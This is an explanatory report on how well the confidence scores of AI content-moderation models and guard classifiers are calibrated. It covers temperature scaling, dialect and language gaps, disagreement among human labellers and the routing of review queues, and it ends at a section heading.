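Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. About 52% of its flags were still correct because half the test items were harmful. If it had the same error rates on a forum where 1% of posts are violations, only 1.1% of its flags would be correct, so moderators would find violations almost as often by picking posts at random.

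OLMo-2-7B had the opposite problem and missed 54% of the harmful items. One of them was the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which contains no slur or swear word. Yet OLMo had the lowest ECE of the five models Hu ranked (Hu excluded Qwen2.5-32B for technical reasons). Someone who chose a moderator by ECE alone would have picked the model that missed the most harmful content.

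Hu also calculated ECE separately for harmful and harmless items. For Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.030 on harmful items, which is nearly perfect, and 0.730 on harmless ones. For OLMo it was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on harmless ones. A reviewer can't tell which figure applies to a particular post without already knowing whether the post is harmful. But the figures show that the items Llama flagged and the items OLMo did not flag need checking.

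All four dedicated guards had lower false-alarm rates and ECEs than the average general-purpose model. Part of this advantage may come from overlap between two of the benchmarks and the training data of WildGuard and Aegis. On benchmarks without a known overlap, the guards' average ECE was 0.13, still below the general-purpose average of 0.205. In exchange for their low false-alarm rates, Llama Guard 3 missed a third of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed half. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a low score from it may only mean that the policy doesn't cover the type of harm present.

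### How much a correction helps

Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one number, reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 in Hu's test of general-purpose models. Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. For Mistral-7B, ECE fell from 0.198 to 0.035. The models were so overconfident that the best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0. At a temperature of 9, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Scaling did not change the verdicts, so Llama-3.1-8B still flagged 85% of the harmless items, though with more appropriate confidence.

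Liu and colleagues got much less from the same method. Llama Guard's average ECE on responses fell from 0.227 to 0.194, Llama Guard 3's average on prompts stayed at 0.161, and MD-Judge's average got worse. The likeliest reason for the difference is that Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of benchmarks, while Liu and colleagues fitted theirs on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. The second situation is closer to that of a platform that buys a guard whose developer adjusted the scores on somebody else's data. (Liu and colleagues also tried only temperatures up to 5, and five of Hu's six models needed a higher one.)

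They also tried contextual calibration, which requires no labelled items. It measures the model's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank prompt, then corrects for that bias. The stricter Aegis guard gives a blank prompt 0.71 for "unsafe" and 0.29 for "safe". Suppose it gives a real prompt 0.80 and 0.20. Dividing each probability by the matching one for the blank prompt gives 1.13 and 0.69, and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives a new "unsafe" score of 0.62.

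On jailbreak prompts, contextual calibration reduced the average ECE from 0.54 to 0.43, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.52. But contextual calibration raised the average on the responses to those prompts, and on ordinary prompts it raised WildGuard's average ECE from 0.144 to 0.241. Unlike temperature scaling, it can also change verdicts. Using it would therefore be risky for a platform without labelled data, which could not tell whether the scores had improved.

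Asking the model to state its confidence is another way to get a better-calibrated number. In Hu's test, OLMo's ECE was 0.040 for stated confidence and 0.127 for token probability, and Llama-3.1-8B's was 0.189 and 0.368. However, for all six general-purpose models, token probability was better at ranking verdicts so that likely errors were at the bottom. A pipeline could therefore reasonably store both, order the queue by token probability, and show the moderator the stated confidence.

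### Leaving the doubtful half to people

The table shows the error rate Hu measured among automated verdicts when a pipeline automates only its highest-confidence verdicts and sends the rest to people.

| Model | All items automated | Most confident 80% | Most confident 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
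| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Setting aside doubtful items lowered every model's error rate more than setting aside items at random did. But a quarter of OLMo's most confident verdicts and a third of Llama's were still wrong. Temperature scaling can't improve these results because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence. OLMo had about the same expected calibration error (ECE) as Qwen2.5-32B, but its error rate on the remaining items was more than five times as high.

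Na found a larger benefit for ResponseGuard, a guard that judges text and images without writing out its reasoning. Setting aside the least confident half of its verdicts reduced the error rate from 17.2% to 5.5%. Images benefited less than text, with 8.4% of the remaining image verdicts wrong compared with 4.1% of the remaining text verdicts.

These results don't measure the mistakes that reviewers would make on the other half. A large platform also couldn't send half of its content to people, so the 80% column is closer to what one might manage, and the improvements there are much smaller.

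### Scores stuck at 0 and 1

Guards that write out an analysis before the verdict have an additional problem. In one that Na tested, 99.8% of the scores were practically 0 or 1. This may not matter to a platform that only wants a yes-or-no answer, but it causes serious trouble for one that needs to keep false alarms rare.

Suppose the forum has 10,000 harmless posts and can tolerate false alarms on 1% of them, or 100 posts. If the guard gives a score of 1.00 to 500 harmless posts and nearly all the real threats, no ordinary threshold will separate the two groups. The forum could try to sort these posts by their log-odds, but differences that small may be mostly noise. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard in Na's test kept only about a tenth of its recall. With the same proportional loss, a guard that normally catches 80% of violations would catch about 8%.

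*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) describes how the scores become so extreme. In one experiment, the researchers stopped a model after each token of its reasoning and checked how likely it was to give the verdict "unsafe". The probability rose steadily as the reasoning continued and approached certainty even for harmless items.

Na tested only one reasoning guard, but the problem doesn't seem to be limited to it. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which compares a new guard with several recent models, also reports that the reasoning models' scores tend to be close to 0 or 1. To compare the models fairly, the paper uses the lowest threshold at which each model flags no more than 5% of safe items, and it treats items with tied scores as a group. This kind of comparison is much more useful than ECE for a platform with limited review capacity.

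ECE can hide the problem, because a guard that is always certain and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of only 0.05. Reasoning can also improve ECE by making verdicts more accurate. Hu tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B that its developers had trained to reason before deciding. Its ECE was 0.109, compared with 0.368 for the original, and its false-alarm rate was 17%, compared with 85%. It was clearly the better moderator. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a model's scores are spread out enough to set a strict threshold, or that reasoning has harmed them.

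ResponseGuard's own scores were much smoother, with an ECE of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015. But when Na used it to check responses sentence by sentence as they appeared, with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the harmless ones. Even when single verdicts are well calibrated, false alarms add up over a whole response, just as they do over an account's messages.

### Different audits of the same guard

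LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average expected calibration error of the 13 models that Lek and colleagues tested for calibration, at 0.0875 over seven benchmarks. It bases its score on the whole text instead of a single verdict word. Llama Guard 3 came next with 0.095, followed by WildGuard with 0.109. The largest Qwen3Guard model had 0.138.

The team also counted confidently wrong answers, defined as errors made with more than 90% confidence. These matter a lot because a pipeline is likely to act on them without human review. In the team's chart, LLaDA-Guard has a low ECE and few of these errors, while Qwen3Guard has substantially more of them.

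It isn't clear how much of LLaDA-Guard's low average calibration error (ECE) comes from its new scoring method. The team also scored items with the same trained model in the ordinary way, by reading the verdict token, and detection got worse, but they published no calibration results for that version. LLaDA-Guard also requires more computation, because by default it scores three partly masked copies of the text under each label. On some test sets, its ECE was much higher than its average. On OpenAI's, for example, it was 0.16, compared with 0.07 for Llama Guard 3.

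Liu and colleagues tested some of the same guards on some of the same benchmarks as Lek and colleagues, and their ECEs were consistently higher:

| Guard | Benchmark | Liu and colleagues | Lek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's test set | 0.139 | 0.071 |
| | XSTest | 0.139 | 0.077 |
| | BeaverTails | 0.323 | 0.266 |
| WildGuard | OpenAI's test set | 0.338 | 0.206 |
| | XSTest | 0.050 | 0.033 |
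| | BeaverTails | 0.232 | 0.127 |

Both teams found that Llama Guard 3 did worst on BeaverTails, a set of chatbot responses, and that WildGuard did worst on OpenAI's test set. But their error figures differ by as much as a factor of two. Differences in how they prepared the data, worded the instructions or grouped the scores into bins could contribute. The teams also disagree about which guard is better calibrated on average. Lek and colleagues found a slightly lower average ECE for Llama Guard 3, while WildGuard did better in Hu's test and in both halves of the earlier audit.

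Two careful teams can get ECEs of 0.07 and 0.14 for the same guard on the same benchmark, so a difference of one or two hundredths between guards means very little. A single ECE in a vendor's brochure is therefore weak evidence, even if the vendor calculated it correctly.

### From balanced tests to live traffic

Safety-Flag contains equal numbers of harmful and harmless items so that a model can't do well by flagging everything, but the best model on a balanced test may not be the best on a real platform. At their error rates, OLMo would make about 320 mistakes in 1,000 items if half were harmful, and Qwen2.5-32B would make about 137. If only 50 were harmful, OLMo would make about 120 mistakes and Qwen2.5-32B about 181. OLMo would still miss more than half of the harmful items, so it would be the better choice only if a miss were less than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

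Real messages also differ from the tidy examples that researchers often use to set thresholds. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside a language model. The researchers set thresholds to flag 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection. On messages from real users, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, because these messages scored higher than the curated ones. Thresholds set on one collection of real messages worked better on another, though not perfectly. A platform can best measure its own false-alarm rate by labeling some of its own harmless messages.

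The wording of the question can also change the results. In Safety-Flag, the model answers "A" to flag an item and "B" to pass it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo's false-alarm rate on the benchmark of immoral acts rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%. The same swap reduced Llama-3.1-8B's false-alarm rate on XSTest, a benchmark of prompts that sound dangerous, from 97% to 33%. Rewording the instructions usually had a smaller effect. The 85% and 54% in Hu's main results therefore describe each model with one prompt, and a developer who uses the same model with another prompt should expect different error rates.

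Most of the models in these audits are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Hu's general-purpose models have 7 to 32 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024. The newest model in the study, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, had a fairly good false-alarm rate of 9.7% and miss rate of 19.4%, but the calibration of its hidden token probabilities is unknown. The tests are good evidence that a highly accurate guard can still give unreliable scores, but they provide little evidence about how large the error is in any current commercial service.

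Some newer models do much better on average. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 open models trained to give a probability for each possible answer. On English questions about safety, knowledge, reasoning and other subjects, the models' average confidence was only 0.4 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Overconfidence is therefore not inevitable, though individual models' confidence ranged from 6.4 points too low to 5.7 points too high.

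### Languages and dialects

Du and colleagues gave the models the same questions in 14 languages. Every model was less accurate in every language other than English. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points on average, but confidence fell by only 1.8. The gap was wider on safety questions, where accuracy fell by 4.3 points and confidence by 1.3.

This matters most to a platform that uses one threshold for every language. For each model, the researchers found the threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers were right in English. With the same threshold, 90.6% were right in Swahili and 90.0% in Tamil, so the error rate in Tamil was twice as high as in English. A reviewer could not see this difference in a review record, because a score of 0.95 looks the same in any language.

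The results for harmful content could be much worse than these averages. On one set of human-translated toxic texts, accuracy was 37 points lower in Swahili than in English and 20 points lower in Thai. Accuracy also depended heavily on the model. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost 14 to 18 points in Tamil across the full set of tasks, while the other 17 lost 3 to 6.

A vendor's multilingual test may miss these problems if a language model translated its items. Du and colleagues compared human and machine translations of the same questions, and the models did better on the machine translations in all 23 comparisons. The machine translations may stay closer to the English originals, which would make them easier for the models than human-written text.

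Using 200 labelled local examples to set a separate threshold for each language raised accuracy among the accepted answers to 94.7% on average. But to reach 95% in Tamil, the models could answer only 60% of the questions, compared with 85% in English. A platform that wanted equally reliable decisions in both languages would have to send 40% of the Tamil items to people, so it would need many more Tamil-speaking reviewers than the amount of Tamil content suggests.

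Models can also treat dialects of English differently. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes 2019 research by Sap and colleagues, who trained models on widely used hate-speech datasets. The models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) looked for similar problems in filters for image generators. It used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five dialects while keeping the meaning the same. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. A description of an unmade bed with a laptop on it scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English. Random typos didn't have the same effect, so the filter was apparently reacting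 to the dialect.

OpenAI's moderation endpoint made the opposite mistake, flagging fewer of the harmful prompts when they were written in dialect. It flagged 30.0% in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Its low overall rate may partly reflect prompts that fall outside OpenAI's categories, but that can't explain the differences between dialects, because the prompts described the same scenes. Whether a moderator should read a score as too high or too low therefore depends on both the filter and the dialect. The dialect prompts were GPT-5.4's imitations, and people who speak these dialects might write quite differently.

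## What disagreement among human labellers does to scores and categories

In a benchmark test, a guard's verdict counts as an error whenever it differs from the label in the dataset. Many of those labels come from people, who often disagree about satire, coded language and reclaimed slurs (insults that some members of the targeted group now use for themselves). When two labellers give opposite answers, the guard can't match both, so some of its recorded errors may reflect disagreement among the labellers.

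Suppose a forum member writes, "Lovely parking, Dan. Did your guide dog help?" Of ten annotators, the people who label data for training and testing, six call the post toxic and four call it a joke. A dataset built on majority votes would store the post as "toxic", the same label it would give a post that all ten called toxic.

### What a score of 0.6 could mean

If a classifier gives the parking joke 0.6, the score could mean a 60% chance that the post is a violation, or that 60% of people would object to it. Two invented groups of 100 posts, all scoring 0.6, show the difference:

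| Posts in the group | Average share of raters who object | Posts labelled "toxic" by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60 that everyone objects to, 40 that nobody does | 60% | 60 |
| 100 that split raters six to four | 60% | 100 |

A moderator can probably settle each case in the first group by reading the post. Reading more carefully won't help much with the second group, because the raters all read the same words and still disagreed. A calibration test using majority labels would also show a gap of 0.40 in the second group, even though the scores predicted the raters' reactions perfectly.

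Small panels make the labels even less reliable, and ShieldGemma's training labels came from panels of three. If 60% of all possible raters would call the joke toxic, most of a panel of three raters chosen at random would call it toxic only 65% of the time. Two such panels would give the joke opposite labels 46% of the time.

Some developers train models on how annotators' labels are split. *Bielik Guard* (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026) describes a Polish guard model trained on the percentage of annotators who put a text in each category. More than 1,500 volunteers labelled 6,885 texts, with seven or eight ratings per text on average. A hate score of 0.66 from this model is an estimate that about two-thirds of such volunteers would call the text hateful.

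Even in this test, the yes-or-no results need careful reading because the cutoffs for annotators and the model differ. The team counted a text as hateful if at least 60% of annotators said it was, but counted the model as flagging it at a score of 0.5 or higher. If 55% of annotators called a text hateful and the model correctly predicted 0.55, the test would record a false alarm.

### Why careful readers disagree

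Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two moderators each flag 20 of 100 posts and give the same verdict on 90. If each had picked 20 posts at random, they would have agreed on about 68, so kappa is (90 − 68) / (100 − 68), or 0.69.

Agreement can be very low even among people from the community that a slur targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities had partly reclaimed. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was between 0.06 and 0.21. These figures are rough, because only 21 people took part and they had no training in a common standard. Still, they suggest that a platform shouldn't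 expect to get one reliable answer by hiring raters from the affected group.

Raters sometimes lack the information they need to label a comment. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), three researchers rechecked hate-speech labels from trained raters. The researchers agreed with 90% of the labels and disagreed with 2%, but couldn't judge the other 8% without the surrounding conversation. One comment in the study, "Shoot that dirtbag horse!", might be a violent threat or a remark about a video game.

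Labellers can also focus on the same words and still choose different labels. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts. Three annotators labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their decisions. Among pairs of annotators who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58% had highlighted largely the same words. This makes careless reading a less likely explanation, though a two-to-one split could still be one person's mistake.

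Disagreement among labellers affects the error rates in benchmark tests. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts that a strong guard model had apparently got wrong, taken from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. The new labels reversed the original safe-or-unsafe label for 27.5% of these prompts. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the new annotators agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.55), but some of the guard's recorded mistakes were probably errors in the original labels.

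### Where the model is sure and people are not

Yadav tested whether a model is uncertain about the same comments that people disagree about. The study covered 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records the share of raters who called each comment toxic. Most came from a sample with extra contested comments, and about 25,000 came from a random sample. A commercial model answered ten yes-or-no questions about each comment, and the whole study cost $3.80.

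In the random sample, when the model gave a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, an average of only 49% of raters had objected to it. Part of the gap arises because the model predicts whether most raters would object, rather than what share would. It could correctly be certain that most would object even if 40% would not. But that can't plausibly explain a gap this large. If at least half the raters had objected to 97% of these comments, the average share could be as low as 49% only if raters were almost evenly split on nearly all of them.

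The model's confidence also didn't help identify which comments were contested. Yadav measured how well confidence could pick out the quarter of comments with the most disagreement, counting a probability near 0.5 as doubt. The AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model gave a probability of 0.96 both to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic, and to another sarcastic comment that only 30% called toxic.

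The average doubt across the six narrower questions about kinds of toxicity did much better, with an AUROC of 0.75.

The weakness of the model's confidence is better established than the remedy. On a smaller set of 435 comments, confidence scored 0.56 and the six questions 0.61, so the advantage was much smaller, and on the hate-speech data from another platform it disappeared. The remedy also made things worse for Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, whose own confidence scored 0.75 on the 435 comments while the narrower questions scored 0.68. (Perspective had an unfair advantage because its training data included Civil Comments.)

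A platform could use the six-question measure to find comments that divide people, but it should first check the measure against its own raters. Yadav's data also can't show whether raters disagreed because a comment was subtle or because some of them made mistakes.

### Why confidence still did better on cost

If the goal is to reduce the harm from bad decisions, the comments that divide people most may not be the ones to send to a reviewer. Yadav's main calculation assigns a penalty of 5 units to leaving up a toxic comment, 1 to removing a harmless one, and 0.5 to a human review. It treats the share of raters who objected to a comment as the probability that the comment is toxic.

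| Share of raters who object | Expected cost of leaving it up | Expected cost of removing it | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

When raters are evenly split, a review saves nothing, because removing the comment costs no more than reviewing it. Reviews save the most when about one rater in six objects to the comment, because leaving it up and removing it then cost the same.

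Yadav summarised each method's performance across every possible division of work between software and people as one number, where lower is better. Sending the model's least confident decisions to people gave 0.504, compared with 0.546 for choosing comments at random. The six-question measure was barely better than random, at 0.542. Perfect knowledge of the raters' answers would have given 0.417, so selecting by confidence gave only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice.

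Choosing comments by the model's confidence worked well here largely by coincidence. The model's scores were so inflated that a comment scoring 0.5 had typically drawn objections from only about 24% of raters. Comments with scores near 0.5 were therefore close to the 17% point where a review is most valuable. When Yadav corrected the scores and sent reviewers the comments nearest to a true 50%, the result was 0.554, worse than choosing at random.

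A platform that improved its calibration but kept the rule "review everything near 0.5" could therefore make its queue less useful. Yadav recommends that platforms with calibrated scores directly calculate the expected harm of a wrong decision, weighting each kind of error by how bad it is. Confidence beat the six-question measure under 12 of the 15 sets of weights Yadav tried, and lost only when missing a toxic comment was treated as just twice as bad as wrongly removing a harmless one.

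Yadav's formula doesn't include any extra value for having a person decide a contested case. A forum might reasonably want a human to judge the parking joke even if automatic removal had the same cost under the formula, because the forum's members are more likely to accept a moderator's decision about their humour. That would be a reason to prefer a measure of disagreement.

### Guard models and frontier models on the same comments

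Guard models did poorly at ranking comments by toxicity. These are results for several of the systems that Yadav compared on the 435 comments:

| Model | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, version trained on Civil Comments | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Perspective | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| gpt-oss-120b, a general-purpose model | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| The cheap commercial model | 0.79 | 0.17 |
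| WildGuard | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Granite Guardian, from IBM | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.57 | 0.43 |

Llama Guard 3 did little better than chance, so its score is a poor guide to how offensive a comment is. This may be because many insults don't break any rule in its policy. The two top-scoring specialist toxicity classifiers had both trained on Civil Comments, so their results probably overstate how well they would do on other data.

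Yadav also compared the cheap model with 14 frontier models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on 33 toxic and 23 non-toxic comments. The cheap model's AUROC was 0.83, and the frontier models ranged from 0.84 to 0.91. Only the best of them, GPT-5.6-sol, was statistically significantly better than the cheap model. The other 13 may also be better, because a test on so few comments could easily miss a real difference.

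Calibration error ranged from 0.05 to 0.19 among the frontier models and was 0.16 for the cheap model. These figures are very imprecise because they come from only 56 comments. The frontier models also wrote their probabilities as text, while the cheap model returned its directly. The comparison suggests that a much cheaper model can be useful for sorting comments, but it isn't enough to establish which models are best calibrated.

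### Choosing which rule a post breaks

A model can be good at recognising violations and still be bad at identifying which rule was broken. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested Jev and Laya, an open-source model that, like Jev, returns choices and probabilities instead of text. One test used 3,302 sentences and Facebook's hate-speech policy, divided into 41 rules. For each sentence, the models had to choose one rule or "no rules broken".

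| Model and information supplied | Violations caught | Violations given the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, written rules | 98.2% | 27.6% |
| Jev, written rules and five past decisions | 96.5% | 54.3% |
| Laya, written rules | 100% | 10.4% |
| Laya, written rules and five past decisions | 99.7% | 25.4% |

With only the written rules, Jev detected nearly every violation but identified the correct rule for little more than a quarter of them. Laya detected every violation only because it flagged every sentence, including the harmless ones.

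Jev was nearly twice as successful at choosing the rule when given five similar sentences with their earlier labels. Past decisions seem to show more than the written rules do about how moderators apply them. But a model can also learn the moderators' old inconsistencies from those decisions, as Mazzoni and Failla point out.

Past decisions also helped Jev on Reddit, where each community has its own rules. In the six largest communities in the test, the share of violations that Jev matched to the right rule rose from 37% to 62%. In a broader test with less relevant material, it rose from 35% to 44%.

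Jev also returned a confidence value for each choice. This table shows how often it was right when that value was at least 0.8:

| Jev's task | Choices with confidence of 0.8 or more | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Safe or unsafe, Bluesky posts | 72% | 94% |
| Which rule, six large Reddit communities | 45% | 80% |
| Which rule, Facebook hate-speech policy | 36% | 76% |
| Which rule, broader Reddit test | 41% | 68% |

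(In the last three rows, "no rules broken" counts as a choice. The models saw past decisions in every test, but the exact information varied.)

So a confidence of 0.8 or more came with an error rate of 6% on one task and 32% on another. A reviewer needs to know whether a confidence score applies to "this is unsafe" or to "this breaks rule 12". Jev's confidence was still useful, because its high-confidence choices were right more often than its choices overall. Laya's confidence was much less useful. On the broader Reddit test, only 4% of Laya's choices reached 0.8, and just over half of those were right.

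These tests may make choosing a category look easier than it is. Mazzoni and Failla removed 175 sentences that broke several of Facebook's rules, because the models could choose only one. In live traffic, such posts would still need a label. But the tests may also count some defensible choices as errors, since they accept only the rule in the dataset.

### Agreeing about the harm but not the category

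Annotators also disagree about categories. They disagreed on about half the posts in HateXplain's training set. Muhumuza and colleagues found that in 43% of the disagreements in its test set, all three annotators thought the post was harmful but differed on whether it was hateful or offensive. On a platform that bans only hate, that difference would decide whether the post stayed up.

The team trained a classifier on the majority labels. It was right on 80% of the posts that annotators agreed on, but only 58% of the disputed ones. For comparison, an annotator chosen at random from the original three would match a two-to-one majority 67% of the time. The classifier's confidence averaged 0.71 even when it wrongly labelled posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive.

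Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, examined 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. They first labelled 100 posts, discussed their disagreements and wrote detailed instructions. Two of them then labelled the full set with high agreement (a kappa of 0.81). But among 1,000 randomly chosen posts, they initially disagreed about 31, more than the 27 they finally judged unsafe. When violations are rare, good overall agreement can still leave a lot of doubt about which posts are violations.

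Most disagreements involved rude, intolerant or threatening content, which Bluesky also leaves to human moderators. The team found that two AI models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, differed in similar ways, even when both had the full policy. Both models often labelled a post unsafe but chose different categories, such as "sexual" and "porn", or "intolerance" and "rude". When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in each case, their agreement was low (kappa 0.27).

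Guard models also disagree about the basic verdict of safe or unsafe. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.66 between Llama Guard and WildGuard, and less than 0.5 between each of them and a third automated judge. Each was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others.

Overlapping categories also cause contradictions. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) compares services that tell advertisers which pages are safe for their brands. The services' categories "Adult" and "Sexual Content" seem similar, yet 155 articles were rated unsafe in only one of them and 24 in both. A missing category label is therefore weak evidence that the content is harmless in that respect.

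Category accuracy can still be high if the test is lenient. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a paper on safety data for guard models, reports accuracy of up to 94%. It grouped overlapping categories into themes and counted any answer from the right theme as correct. That is reasonable for identifying the general kind of harm, but less so if hate leads to a ban and profanity only to a warning.

People agree well when they only have to confirm a category. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a study of Arabic prompts, two annotators judged whether a proposed category fit each of 291 prompts that both considered harmful. They agreed on 94% of them (kappa 0.84). But accepting "harassment" as a reasonable label is easier than choosing it from a list, and some of the prompts might have fit another category equally well. A moderator who sees a suggested category on the screen is in the same position and may accept it without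 considering the alternatives.

### Whether to remove disagreement or record it

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise that a clearer policy should remove. The three annotators for *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) had to judge chatbot responses by written guidelines instead of their own beliefs, and their agreement was 0.83 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. This approach is appealing for a platform because whether a user's post stays up shouldn't depend on which moderator reviews it.

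Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe a way to find the unclear parts of a policy before training a model on it:

1. Someone writes a policy, and a language model rewords it without changing the meaning.
2. An AI labelling tool applies both versions to the same texts.
3. People read the texts that got different labels and revise the policy to make it clearer.
4. The team repeats the process until the two sets of labels match closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

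This is an efficient way to find ambiguous wording, but it only measures whether one AI tool reads two versions of a policy the same way. Two people might still read the policy differently. The team also accepts that highly subjective categories may never reach the required level of agreement. Their finished model had an F1 score of 0.91 on hate speech but only 0.73 on harassment, and they couldn't tell whether the subject or the data caused the difference.

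Other researchers want to keep the disagreement. Wróbel and colleagues see a split vote as information about ambiguity, culture and personal moral judgement. They chose not to report ordinary agreement statistics because those assume each text has one correct label. But a split vote isn't always meaningful, and *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026), which uses disagreement to choose posts for review, warns that disagreement doesn't directly measure ambiguity or a conflict of values.

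A platform can use both approaches if it first finds out why people disagreed. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, sorts labelling disagreements into four kinds: mistakes, different answers that are both correct, consequences of an earlier disagreement, and cases that fit none of these. The forum could correct the mistakes and allow two labels where both are right. A clearer rule could also settle whether jokes about disability count as harassment, but not whether Dan and the person who wrote the parking joke are friends.

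The two approaches require different records. If the forum treats one written rule as the right answer, the moderator needs the exact clause and the policy version, and a score of 0.6 should indicate uncertainty about whether that clause applies. If the forum wants to preserve disagreement, the record should give the predicted share of raters who would object (about 60%), identify the group of raters, and show any other category that scored nearly as high. In both cases, the score field needs a more informative name than "confidence".

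Keeping annotators' disagreement in the training data won't necessarily make a model more accurate. Muhumuza and colleagues compared a classifier trained on majority votes with a second trained on the proportions of votes and a third trained to imitate individual annotators. On posts where annotators had disagreed between hateful and offensive, average confidence in wrong answers was 0.71 for the first classifier, 0.65 for the second and 0.50 for the third. But neither the second nor the third was significantly more accurate on those posts than the first. The lower scores would help a moderator see that a post was contested, but the moderator would still have to decide what to do with it.

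## What replayed review queues show about sending items to people

A platform with few reviewers has to choose which items they see. To compare rules for choosing, researchers replay labelled data. They let a model decide most of the items, pretend reviewers handled the rest, and count the mistakes that remain. This works because every item in the dataset has a label, including the ones no reviewer would have seen.

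### Ten posts and time for three

Suppose ten posts on the forum are waiting for review and the moderator has time to read three. The software removes any of the other seven that score 0.50 or more and publishes the rest. The forum counts a missed threat as 20 units of harm, a missed insult as 2 and a wrongful removal as 4.

| Post | Category | Score | Automatic decision | Correct answer | Expected cost |
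|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Threat | 0.96 | Remove | Violation | 0.16 |
| B | Insult | 0.93 | Remove | Violation | 0.28 |
| C | Insult | 0.90 | Remove | Violation | 0.40 |
| D | Insult | 0.75 | Remove | Harmless | 1.00 |
| E | Insult | 0.55 | Remove | Harmless | 1.80 |
| F | Insult | 0.52 | Remove | Violation | 1.92 |
| G | Insult | 0.46 | Publish | Violation | 0.92 |
| H | Threat | 0.30 | Publish | Violation | 6.00 |
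| I | Threat | 0.20 | Publish | Harmless | 4.00 |
| J | Insult | 0.04 | Publish | Harmless | 0.08 |

The expected costs are calculated by treating each score as a probability, so publishing post H has an expected cost of 0.30 × 20 = 6. Without review, the software makes four mistakes. It wrongly removes D and E, and misses the insult in G and the threat in H.

| Which posts the moderator reads | Posts | Mistakes left | Cost of those mistakes |
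|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 | 30 |
| Highest scores | A, B, C | 4 | 30 |
| Least confident decisions | E, F, G | 2 | 24 |
| Highest expected costs | F, H, I | 3 | 10 |

Reading the highest-scoring posts achieves nothing, because the software was already right about them. Reading the posts closest to 0.50 leaves the fewest mistakes, but one of them is a missed threat. Choosing by expected cost leaves more mistakes, but much less harmful ones. (Yadav's comments showed a related conflict between choosing what divides people and choosing what costs most.)

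These results depend on what happens to unread posts. If only a moderator can remove a post, the software publishes all the unread ones, and reading the highest-scoring posts leaves a loss of 24. Reading the posts with scores closest to 0.50 leaves a loss of 44, because the threat in A stays up. Choosing by expected loss now means reading A, H and I, which leaves a loss of 8.

Large platforms use more information than this. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta ranks the jobs in its review queues by predicted severity, predicted views and review time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a ranking should also reflect whether a reviewer can still do something about the mistake. In its test on language models' answers, with time to review 20% of them, this ranking performed about as well as ranking by risk alone on one measure. It did better on another,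 but only under the paper's assumptions about which mistakes reviewers could fix.

### Jigsaw's simulated moderators

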